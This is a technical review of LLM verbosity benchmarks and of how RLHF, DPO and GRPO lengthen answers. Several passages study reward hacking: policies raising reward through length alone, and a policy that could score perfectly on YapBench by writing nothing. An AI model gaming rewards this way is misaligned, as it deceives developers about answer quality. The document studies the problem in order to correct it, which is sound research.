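GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the table, had the lowest YapIndex of the 76 models, and GLM-4.5 had the highest. Many of the differences between neighbouring models are within the margin of error. For example, GPT-5.2's 95% interval extends about 17 characters either way, which covers the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

The categories differ so much that the overall index can be misleading. Grok 4 typically added two characters to a command but 248 to a fact, while GPT-5 was brief with facts and wordy with ambiguous messages. When the entire prompt was "42", Gemini 3 Flash wrote about Douglas Adams, the atomic number of molybdenum, rainbows, baseball and Spider-Man.

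An answer can have a small positive YapScore without being verbose. "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter." scores 43 because the minimal answer is the single word "Jupiter". GPT-5.2's median of 49.5 on factual questions is therefore roughly what a model would get for always answering in one complete sentence, which few readers would call verbose. GLM-4.5's median of 985.5 is more than the length of the technical answer about ears.

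Reasoning had no consistent effect on the verbosity of the visible answer. It lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's YapIndex from 426 to 215, raised Qwen-Plus's from 267 to 800, and barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's.

Among the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and YapIndex was 0.21, which Borisov and colleagues read as a mild tendency for newer models to be more verbose. But release date accounts for only about 4% of the variation in YapIndex, and the approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.05 to 0.45. The evidence is weaker still because models from the same developer tend to resemble one another. The published ranking includes only models released by the end of 2025, though the benchmark's live leaderboard is meant to add newer ones.

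To estimate cost, the benchmark switches to measuring excess length in tokens and multiplies it by each model's token price. GPT-4 had the third-lowest YapIndex, but because its tokens were expensive, it was among the ten most expensive models on this measure, at $1.39 of excess text per 1,000 prompts.

YapBench does not check whether answers are correct. The wrong answer "Jane Austen", at 11 characters, is short enough to get a perfect score of 0 on the question about *1984*, and so is an empty reply. Borisov and colleagues consider the factual and coding prompts so easy that nearly any model will answer them correctly. That assumption is reasonable for comparing finished models, but the score would be dangerous as a training reward unless the developer also checked correctness, because a policy could get a perfect score by writing nothing.

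YapBench also covers only prompts for which a short answer is best. Borisov and colleagues rewrote or removed prompts when they repeatedly disagreed about the minimal answer, which made the scores more reliable but excluded cases where people differ about how much detail they want. A model could do well on the benchmark and still give a two-line reply to a request for a detailed lesson. The researchers plan to add prompts that need long answers as a control. The score also doesn't identify the cause of the excess length, which could be a habit learned in training or the model's uncertainty.

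### Ratings relative to the prompt

Human raters can judge verbosity on any prompt, without a minimal answer to compare with. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* define five levels:

| Rating | Description |
|---|---|
| 1: succinct | As concise as possible, with nothing beyond the request |
| 2: pretty short | Short, but with some words or details left to cut |
| 3: intermediate | Long enough for a full answer, neither wordy nor especially concise |
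| 4: moderately long | On the long side, but not yet fully detailed or rambling |
| 5: verbose | Particularly long, wordy or detailed for what the prompt requested |

Raters judge an answer's length against the length the prompt leads them to expect. A bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct, but an answer that also restates the question and gives reasons is verbose. Two answers of equal length can therefore get different ratings, and a wrong answer can still be succinct.

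An answer can get a verbosity rating of 5 whether its extra length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail", so the rating is not necessarily a criticism. Raters mark down irrelevant and repeated material under a separate coherence score. To find padding in these data, researchers would need to look for answers with high verbosity and low coherence.

Raters agree less about verbosity than about helpfulness. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that gives large disagreements more weight, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. After clearer instructions and extensive filtering, kappa rose from 0.34 to 0.55 for verbosity and from 0.47 to 0.79 for helpfulness. The comparison slightly favours helpfulness, because the last filter removed answers whose helpfulness ratings differed too much. Even so,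 a model trained to predict verbosity ratings would learn from fairly noisy labels.

The next table gives the Pearson correlation of each rating, and of length in characters, with rated helpfulness.

| Measure | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Characters in answer | 0.20 | 0.08 |

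Complexity here means the difficulty of the language, from words a young child would understand to the vocabulary of an expert. Complexity and verbosity are weakly related to helpfulness, and the relationship between verbosity and helpfulness almost disappears in the newer dataset. Wang and colleagues conclude that verbosity influenced their annotators less than the earlier ones. The change could also be due to differences in the answers, because many in HelpSteer were terse, so a longer one may have been more likely to cover everything the user needed.

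In HelpSteer2, helpfulness has a correlation of 0.94 with correctness and 0.06 with verbosity, so the correlation between verbosity and correctness must lie between about −0.28 and 0.39. More verbose answers were therefore neither reliably more correct nor reliably less correct. The same calculation barely limits the possible correlation between verbosity and complexity, because neither is closely correlated with helpfulness.

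Length could still affect preferences even though its correlation with helpfulness is only 0.06. Answers could be unhelpful if they are either too short or too long, and the two effects would partly cancel in a linear correlation. The figure also pools answers to thousands of prompts, whereas preference training compares two answers to the same prompt. Raters could consistently favour the longer answer in each pair even if length and helpfulness were almost unrelated across the whole dataset.

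The annotators' written reasons suggest that they often thought about length. The *HelpSteer3-Preference* guidelines told them to use length only to break ties, by preferring the shorter answer. Yet 31.2% of their explanations contained words such as "concise", "detailed" or "longer". This percentage does not show which way length influenced their choices, because it combines praise for short answers with praise for long ones. An annotator who calls an answer "detailed" may also mostly mean that it is complete.

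### Compressing the answer

Redundancy offers another way to measure verbosity without a minimal answer or human raters. Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, call an answer concise if nobody can remove a word without harming its meaning or accuracy. To estimate how close an answer comes to this ideal, they ask a language model to shorten it in three ways: by summarising it in new words, by selecting its most relevant sentences, and by deleting every word it can spare. The score is the average share of the original length that remains:

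$$\text{ConCISE} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{|AS|}{|A|} + \frac{|ES|}{|A|} + \frac{|RW|}{|A|}\right)$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of words in the answer, and $|AS|$, $|ES|$ and $|RW|$ are the lengths of the summary, the selected sentences and the pruned text. If a model shortens a 60-word answer to 24, 30 and 36 words respectively, the score is $(0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6)/3 = 0.5$. Higher scores mean more concise answers. The paper's text defines the last three as differences in length, but padding would then raise the score, which contradicts the reported results.

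A language model also checks whether each shortened version keeps the original meaning and all the names, dates and places. But the formula does not use the result, so a shortened version that drops an essential fact could still make the original look wordy.

Ghafari and colleagues tested the ConCISE score on answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. GPT-4o wrote a longer version of each answer, with filler and repetition but no new facts, and three people rated the answers from 1 for very verbose to 5 for very concise. The rank correlation between ConCISE and the human ratings was 0.63 when GPT-4o did the compression, and between 0.47 and 0.54 with three other models. When people chose the more concise of two answers, ConCISE matched their choice 90% to 94% of the time, depending on the model.

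These results are less impressive than they look. GPT-4o was instructed to make the padded answers notably longer, so if each pair consisted of an answer and its padded version, choosing the one with fewer words would probably have done just as well. Ghafari and colleagues did not compare their score with a word count. A harder test would use pairs in which the longer answer contained more useful information.

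The study compared ConCISE with asking GPT for a judgement, which worked badly. GPT's conciseness scores from 0 to 10 had a correlation of −0.11 with the human ratings, which is indistinguishable from zero. When GPT had to choose the more concise of two answers, it agreed with people only 39% of the time, which is below chance. The scoring prompt didn't include the question or define the levels of the scale, so a better prompt might have helped. *AMoPO* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses a more detailed prompt for GPT-4o, which includes the user's instruction and describes each level of the HelpSteer verbosity scale. Developers should compare such ratings with human ones before relying on them.

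ConCISE and YapBench can score the same answer differently. When Borisov and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 for the largest planet, it named Jupiter and added a list of facts about the planet's size, mass, composition and storms. YapBench counts the whole list as excess. ConCISE would probably rate it as fairly concise, because most of the facts are distinct and a model could not delete them without losing information. Borisov and colleagues object that ConCISE uses the original answer as its reference and does not account for how much the task required. ConCISE also needs extra calls to a language model, and its results depend on which model does the compressing.

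Some redundancy is useful. Ghafari and colleagues give the examples of regulatory disclosures in finance and extra explanation in education. A model told to delete every non-essential word might also remove definitions, keeping the name "acute respiratory distress syndrome" but cutting the explanation that it is a serious lung disease. Training a model to raise its ConCISE score could therefore make its answers harder for beginners to read.

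## Why preference training makes answers longer

In common preference datasets, chosen answers are slightly longer than rejected ones. Training on such data can lengthen a model's answers much more, sometimes doubling them. Reward models exaggerate the labels' tilt toward longer answers, and DPO and GRPO each affect length in their own ways.

### The gap in the data

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured answer lengths in two widely used human-labelled datasets. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH), chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of 5%. In TL;DR, which contains short summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2, a difference of 8%. Lengths in HH varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 74 tokens, so a developer reading the data would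 be unlikely to notice an average difference of four tokens.

Averages over a whole dataset don't show what happened within each pair. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, counted how often the longer of two answers was the chosen one. Theirs was the first detailed study of length in RLHF, and it used three datasets:

- WebGPT, with 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions;
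- Stack, with 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where upvotes decided the winner;
- RLCD, with 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies and no human labels, because a model wrote the rejected replies under instructions such as "generate unhelpful outputs".

The longer answer won in 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of the Stack pairs and 63.1% of the RLCD pairs. A longer answer may win because it includes useful content that the shorter one leaves out, so these figures don't prove that the labels were biased.

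RLHF amplifies slight preferences. With the KL weight of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, a 55.7% preference for the longer answer would multiply its odds by more than 300 at the optimum.

### How much of the reward gain came from length

For each dataset, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model and then used PPO to train a policy against it, starting from an SFT version of Llama 7B. The table shows length at each stage.

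| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on preference pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

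Each correlation is calculated across eight answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't reflect differences between prompts. The WebGPT reward model's correlation of 0.72 means, by the usual approximation, that it scored the longer of two answers higher about three quarters of the time. People had preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs.

To calculate the last row, the researchers sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each bucket:

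$$\text{non-length share} = \frac{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{SFT}}\right)}{\bar r^{\,\text{PPO}} - \bar r^{\,\text{SFT}}}$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bucket $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and $\bar r$ is an average reward. Rewards would have risen within the buckets if PPO had improved answers without lengthening them. On WebGPT the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within buckets, so nearly all the gain came from longer answers.

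The exact shares are uncertain. PPO lengthened the WebGPT answers so much that few buckets contained answers from both models, so the researchers repeated the run with three times the KL penalty. This kept the average answer at 120 tokens, and the non-length share rose to 15.1%. Stack's higher share may also be weak evidence about its reward model, because the SFT answers there were already close to the maximum length, which left PPO less room to gain reward by lengthening them. The method also counts anything that usually comes with length, including additional facts, as an effect of length.

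Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored the content of the answer:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target length $L$ was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. On WebGPT, the reward was 1 for an answer of 156 tokens, 0.5 for 78 tokens and 0 for 312 tokens. For comparison, the researchers also sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. The table shows how often a panel of LLM judges preferred each method's answers to ordinary SFT answers, with average lengths in tokens in brackets.

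| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The formula did about as well as the learned reward models, so anything else those models had learned made no visible difference to the judges. The judges may have favored longer answers, but that can't explain the whole result. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest SFT answers were longer than those of the policy trained on the formula, yet they won only about half the time.

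Training on length must therefore have changed the answers in other ways too. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty caused these changes. The penalty discourages writing that differs sharply from the SFT model's, as repetitive filler would, so the policy may have lengthened its answers by describing things more fully. Without the penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens on WebGPT and 163 on RLCD, but their win rates fell to 53% and 51%.

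To find out why the reward models depended so heavily on length, the researchers recorded how far each model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one over several rounds of training. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, which suggests that the models learned little from them. When a model was confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter answer was the chosen one. The models may therefore have learned to rely on length from a fairly small set of easy pairs.

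Preference training makes answers longer partly because longer answers win more often in the data, but that isn't the only cause. Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often almost eliminated the correlation with length on WebGPT and Stack, but only reduced it from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD.

### Newer reward models

Developers have since selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and some reward models now penalise padding instead. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an older reward model based on the language model DeBERTa and four newer ones, three from the Skywork family and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI).

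The researchers built their test from GSM8K, a collection of primary-school maths problems. Llama 3.1 8B attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers sampled one correct and one wrong solution per problem. The wrong solutions averaged 184 words and the correct ones 171. The researchers then told the same model to rewrite each correct solution in a "much more verbose way", at least two to three times longer and with the same final answer. These padded solutions averaged 477 words.

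Each reward model chose between the wrong solution and one of the two correct versions. If length had no effect, its accuracy would be the same for both versions. The table shows the percentage of correct choices before and after the researchers applied a correction to the reward models.

| Reward model | Normal | Padded | Normal, corrected | Padded, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
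| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |

The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the two solutions had similar lengths. It reached 83.7% accuracy on the padded versions because padding had made the correct solution the longer one. Padding instead lowered the newer models' accuracy by 7.5 to 25 percentage points.

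Fein and colleagues describe this as overcorrection. A reward model shouldn't prefer a wrong answer because the correct one is long, even though a reader might well dislike a 477-word solution to a simple sum. The size of the effect is less certain, because Llama may have introduced errors while nearly tripling the length of its solutions. The test also contained no padded wrong solutions, so it didn't measure how often a long wrong answer would beat a short correct one.

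On ordinary answers, the newer reward models hardly rewarded concision. Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model write 64 solutions to each GSM8K problem, without instructing it to pad them, and correlated reward with length within each set. The correlation was 0.30 for DeBERTa but between −0.02 and 0.03 for the newer models. A policy whose solutions varied in length no more than these would therefore gain little reward from the newer models by writing shorter ones.

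The results differed on general instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark. The three Skywork models still slightly favoured longer answers, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.13, while AllenAI's model slightly favoured shorter ones (−0.06). Singhal and colleagues found much higher correlations in 2023, from 0.55 to 0.72. But the old DeBERTa model's correlation was also only 0.17 on this test, so part of the difference probably comes from the prompts and answers rather than from better reward models.

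Across RewardBench2, a broad benchmark for reward models, the newer models' rewards rose more clearly with answer length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. These correlations pool answers to different prompts, so they may be partly due to some prompts both calling for long answers and tending to get good ones.

The correction works inside the reward model. The network represents an answer as a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$, which its last layer turns into a score. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over padded solutions and over normal ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that represents padding. They then removed that direction from every answer before scoring it:

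$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

The method needs no retraining. It reduced the accuracy gap from 25 points to 6.4 for AllenAI's model, but only from 7.5 to 5.5 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The practical gains were small. When the reward models picked the best of 64 GSM8K solutions, the correction raised their average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. The whole gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the average of the four newer models stayed at 69.4%. For AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues built a new direction from long and short answers to its prompts. After an adjustment for length, the answers picked by the corrected models beat those picked by the uncorrected models slightly more than half the time for four of the five models, but only 46% of the time for AllenAI's. The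 researchers didn't train policies against the reward models, so the correction's effect on the length of a policy's answers is unknown.

### DPO and the sum over tokens

DPO also makes answers longer. One reason is the way a language model assigns a probability to an answer. It multiplies the probabilities of the individual tokens, so the logarithm of the result is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

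Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. In the DPO loss, the margin between the chosen and the rejected answer is the difference between two such sums:

$$m = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x, y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,t}\mid x, y_{w,<t})} \;-\; \beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,t}\mid x, y_{l,<t})}$$

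Suppose a rater prefers the 87-word technical answer about ears to the 34-word plain one, each word is one token, and $\beta = 0.1$. If training raises the log-probability of every token in the technical answer by 0.05, that adds $0.1 \times 0.05 \times 87 = 0.435$ to the margin. Lowering the log-probability of every token in the plain answer by the same amount adds 0.17. About 72% of the increase in the margin therefore comes from making the longer answer more probable.

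If the rater instead prefers the plain answer, the same changes in the opposite direction produce the same total, but 72% of it comes from making the technical answer less probable. This teaches the model to avoid one long answer without teaching it to be brief, and the lost probability may go to another long explanation.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, consider this asymmetry the main cause of verbosity in DPO. Their argument compares how sensitive the loss is to the probabilities of the two whole answers:

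$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right| \Bigg/ \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}$$

Each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so the longer answer is usually much less probable. If every token had a probability of 0.8, the plain answer would be about 137,000 times as probable as the technical one, and the loss would be 137,000 times as sensitive to the technical answer's probability as to the plain answer's. Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO strongly raises the probability of a long chosen answer, but when the chosen answer is short, DPO mostly lowers the probability of the long rejected one.

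This calculation greatly overstates the effect. Training adjusts the model's weights, and a change in the weights alters a tiny probability by a correspondingly tiny amount. In the gradient with respect to the weights, the two factors cancel:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

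Both answers now have the same coefficient, regardless of their probabilities. Length still matters because each answer's gradient is a sum over its tokens. The sum has 87 terms for the technical answer and 34 for the plain one, so the imbalance is closer to a factor of 2.6 than to 137,000.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues gives better support for the explanation. When they reduced the weight of the extra tokens in the longer answer of each pair, the trained models' answers were 10% to 40% shorter than with standard DPO. They also found that more capable models were less sensitive to length during DPO training.

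Park and colleagues measured how much DPO lengthens answers by training Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on HH and TL;DR. The trained model's answers averaged about twice the length of those in the datasets, although the chosen answers in the data were only 5% to 8% longer than the rejected ones. Lower values of $\beta$, which let the policy move further from the reference model, produced longer answers. In an HH run with $\beta = 0.1$, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data). The win rate, judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point, but answers kept getting longer.

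To explain the growth, Park and colleagues examined the reward that DPO implicitly assigns to an answer, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. On the datasets' own answers, this reward had little or no relationship with length. On answers the trained policy wrote, length accounted for 30% to 46% of the variation in reward. They conclude that DPO has the same weakness as RLHF, in which the reward becomes unreliable on text unlike the training data and training then favors answers that the reward overrates.

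However, part of that relationship follows from how the implicit reward is calculated. A policy tends to write tokens that it considers more probable than the reference model does, and the implicit reward adds up these differences. A longer answer would therefore tend to get a higher implicit reward even if the policy had learned nothing about length. So we can't use the 30% to 46% to work out how much of the doubling came from exploiting errors in the reward.

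### GRPO and division by length

In DPO, long answers can have too much influence on the update. In GRPO they can have too little, and that can make answers longer too. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced the problem to a division by length in the objective. Leaving out the limits on the size of each update, the objective is

$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{GRPO}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\rho_{i,t}\,A_i$$

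where $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $y_i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. Dividing by $|y_i|$ spreads the advantage across the tokens, so each token in a long answer gets a smaller share.

Suppose a policy writes four answers to a maths problem. Two have 100 tokens each and two have 1,000, and one answer of each length is correct. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. The table leaves out the factor $1/G$, which is the same for all four.

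| Answer | Weight per token | Total weight | Total weight without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +0.010 | +1 | +100 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | +1 | +1,000 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.010 | −1 | −100 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −1 | −1,000 |

Each token in the long wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty given to each token in the short wrong answer. Training therefore affects short answers more strongly, discouraging them more when they are wrong and encouraging them more when they are correct. Without the division, every token would have a weight of +1 or −1, as in the standard policy gradient method on which this kind of reinforcement learning is based.

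The division doesn't reward length by itself. In this example, long and short answers are correct equally often, so the effects cancel at each length. The problem arises when long answers to a prompt are wrong more often than short ones. The standard gradient would then push hard against the long answers, but GRPO pushes against them only weakly.

This could account for some of the growth in the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning, which many people have taken as a sign that the model was learning to think more carefully. When Liu and colleagues removed the division by length, wrong answers stopped getting longer and reasoning performance didn't drop. They also removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing the division by length.

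*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, finding that a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct answers. In *R²PO* (2026), correct answers to 100 GSM8K problems still averaged 212 tokens after 100 steps of GRPO, while the average wrong answer grew from 281 to 295. The increase in wrong answers' length fits the explanation, but it is small and could have another cause. As a model improves, it stops failing on the easier problems, and the harder ones it still gets wrong may need longer solutions.

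*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has little effect in GRPO, because the contributions of correct and wrong answers roughly balance at each step. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that computes one probability ratio for the whole answer instead of one per token. GSPO's limits on update size exclude many more tokens, and correct answers come to dominate the remaining updates. Because the division favours short correct answers, GSPO's answers tend to become shorter. The same division can therefore lengthen or shorten answers, depending on the rest of the algorithm.

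Liu and colleagues also found the division by length in several popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's objective doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where it does no harm because every training text has the same length. The results of RLHF studies that used such code could therefore include a length effect from the optimiser as well as one from the reward model.

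Most of this evidence comes from maths problems, where the token count includes the working as well as the final answer. In chat training, the scores come from a reward model, which may score long answers higher. The division would then also weaken the reinforcement of those answers, so its overall effect on the length of chat answers is harder to predict.

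## Taking length out of the training signal

Developers can correct for length in the DPO loss, in the reward model, or in the reward that a policy earns during reinforcement learning. Corrections to the loss or the reward model are mostly meant to keep training from favoring either long or short responses. Many length penalties in reinforcement learning go further and favor short responses, which risks teaching the policy to give short wrong answers.

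### A length penalty inside DPO

Park and colleagues went back to the RLHF objective behind DPO and subtracted a penalty of $\alpha$ for every token in the answer:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The exact solution has the same form as before, with $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$ in place of $r(x,y)$. Solving it for the reward gives

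$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x) + \alpha|y|$$

In the Bradley-Terry model $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels again, but the length terms remain because the two answers have different lengths. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{R\text{-}DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(m + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

where $m$ is DPO's usual margin. It may seem odd that a penalty on length increases the margin when the chosen answer is longer. The added term treats length as the explanation for part of the rater's choice, which leaves the policy less to learn from that pair.

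Suppose $\alpha = 0.01$ and a rater chose a 300-token answer over a 200-token one. At the start of training $m = 0$, so the pair's gradient weight is $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$ instead of 0.50. If the rater had chosen the 200-token answer, the weight would be $\sigma(1) = 0.73$.

Even a small $\alpha$ can be a strong penalty, because its effect depends on the ratio $\alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, at the optimum, ten more tokens multiply an answer's odds by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. Halving $\beta$ would double the exponent, so developers need to tune the two numbers together.

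Park and colleagues tested the method on Pythia 2.8B. With $\alpha = 0.01$ on the HH dialogues and 0.05 on the TL;DR summaries, answers were only slightly longer than the SFT model's. GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each run with the datasets' chosen answers. At the same $\beta$, the penalty slightly raised the win rate on HH and slightly lowered it on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so a similar win rate with shorter answers is a fairly good result.

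The researchers also compared runs that produced answers of equal length. A developer can limit length without a length penalty by raising $\beta$, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model in every respect. Runs with a low $\beta$ and a length penalty matched the average length of unpenalised runs with $\beta = 0.5$, but their win rates were close to 20% higher on HH and 15% higher on TL;DR. Their policies also moved further from the reference model, because the penalty restrained length but left them free to change in other ways.

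### Discounting or averaging the tokens

The method of Liu and colleagues, LD-DPO, reduces the influence of the extra tokens in the longer answer of each pair. If the shorter answer has $k$ tokens, LD-DPO replaces an answer's log-probability with

$$\log\hat\pi(y\mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{k}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \;+\; \delta\sum_{t=k+1}^{|y|}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The discount $\delta$ ($\alpha$ in the paper) lies between 0 and 1. Setting it to 1 gives standard DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores every token after position $k$.

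In the earlier DPO example, the 87-word technical answer about ears contributed 72% of the change in the margin, and the 34-word plain answer contributed the rest. With $\delta = 0.5$ the technical answer's share falls to 64%, and with $\delta = 0$ it falls to 50%.

LD-DPO discounts tokens by position, regardless of what they contribute. The first 34 words of the technical answer are its first two sentences, so the discount would apply to "tensor veli palatini", but also to the explanation of how the Eustachian tube opens and the advice about colds. This may be why ignoring the extra tokens completely didn't work best. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, most of the shortening came from lowering $\delta$ from 1 to 0.5, where answer quality peaked. Lower values reduced quality and made answers only a little shorter.

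Meng et al. (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced the sum over tokens with an average. SimPO (simple preference optimisation) also drops the reference model, so an answer's reward depends only on the policy:

$$r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The loss is $-\log\sigma\big(r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y_w) - r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y_l) - \gamma\big)$, averaged over the pairs, where $\gamma$ is how far the chosen answer's reward should exceed the rejected one's. *MDPO* (2025) explains that SimPO bases its reward on the average log-probability because models approximately maximise that quantity when they generate text.

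Without a reference model, the average is essential. If every token had a probability of 0.8, the log-probabilities would sum to −19.4 for the technical answer about ears and −7.6 for the plain one. Multiplied by $\beta = 2$, the difference is almost 24. A loss based on these sums would give the pair nearly full weight if the technical answer was chosen and almost none if the plain answer was. DPO avoids this imbalance at the start of training, when its probability ratios are all 1. An ablation in *SimPO* fits this account. The model trained without the average learned poorly from pairs in which the shorter answer had won, and its rewards rose strongly with length.

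The average log-probability per token doesn't favour short answers, though, and it can even rise when a model adds predictable filler. For example, 34 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have an average of −0.69, and adding 34 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each raises it to −0.40.

A developer using SimPO can train a model to give shorter answers by labelling the shorter answer in each pair as chosen. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), training on a preference for shorter answers to maths problems cut their average length by about 30% to 60%, with no large loss of accuracy. Wrong answers were much longer than correct ones before training, and most of the reduction came from shortening the wrong ones.

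### The DPO variants compared

Liu and colleagues compared these methods on three model families. For the "base" versions, they first ran SFT on UltraChat, a set of 200,000 conversations. For the others, they started from the developers' chat models. They then trained every model on the 60,000 preference pairs in UltraFeedback. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 as percentages, with average token counts in brackets. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge.

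| Model | Before | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 6.6 (220) | 6.7 (266) | 7.6 (198) | 7.3 (246) | 10.4 (208) |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 23.5 (452) | 25.5 (487) | 26.3 (461) | 26.4 (471) | 28.2 (449) |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 8.4 (167) | 12.6 (235) | 12.2 (155) | 10.0 (194) | 16.8 (144) |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 38.3 (326) | 40.2 (393) | 41.1 (318) | 39.1 (374) | 44.0 (308) |
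| Qwen2 7B, base | 7.6 (173) | 10.2 (204) | 8.8 (168) | 12.1 (181) | 12.1 (155) |
| Qwen2 7B, chat | 34.1 (373) | 35.6 (437) | 38.9 (365) | 35.1 (430) | 40.9 (356) |

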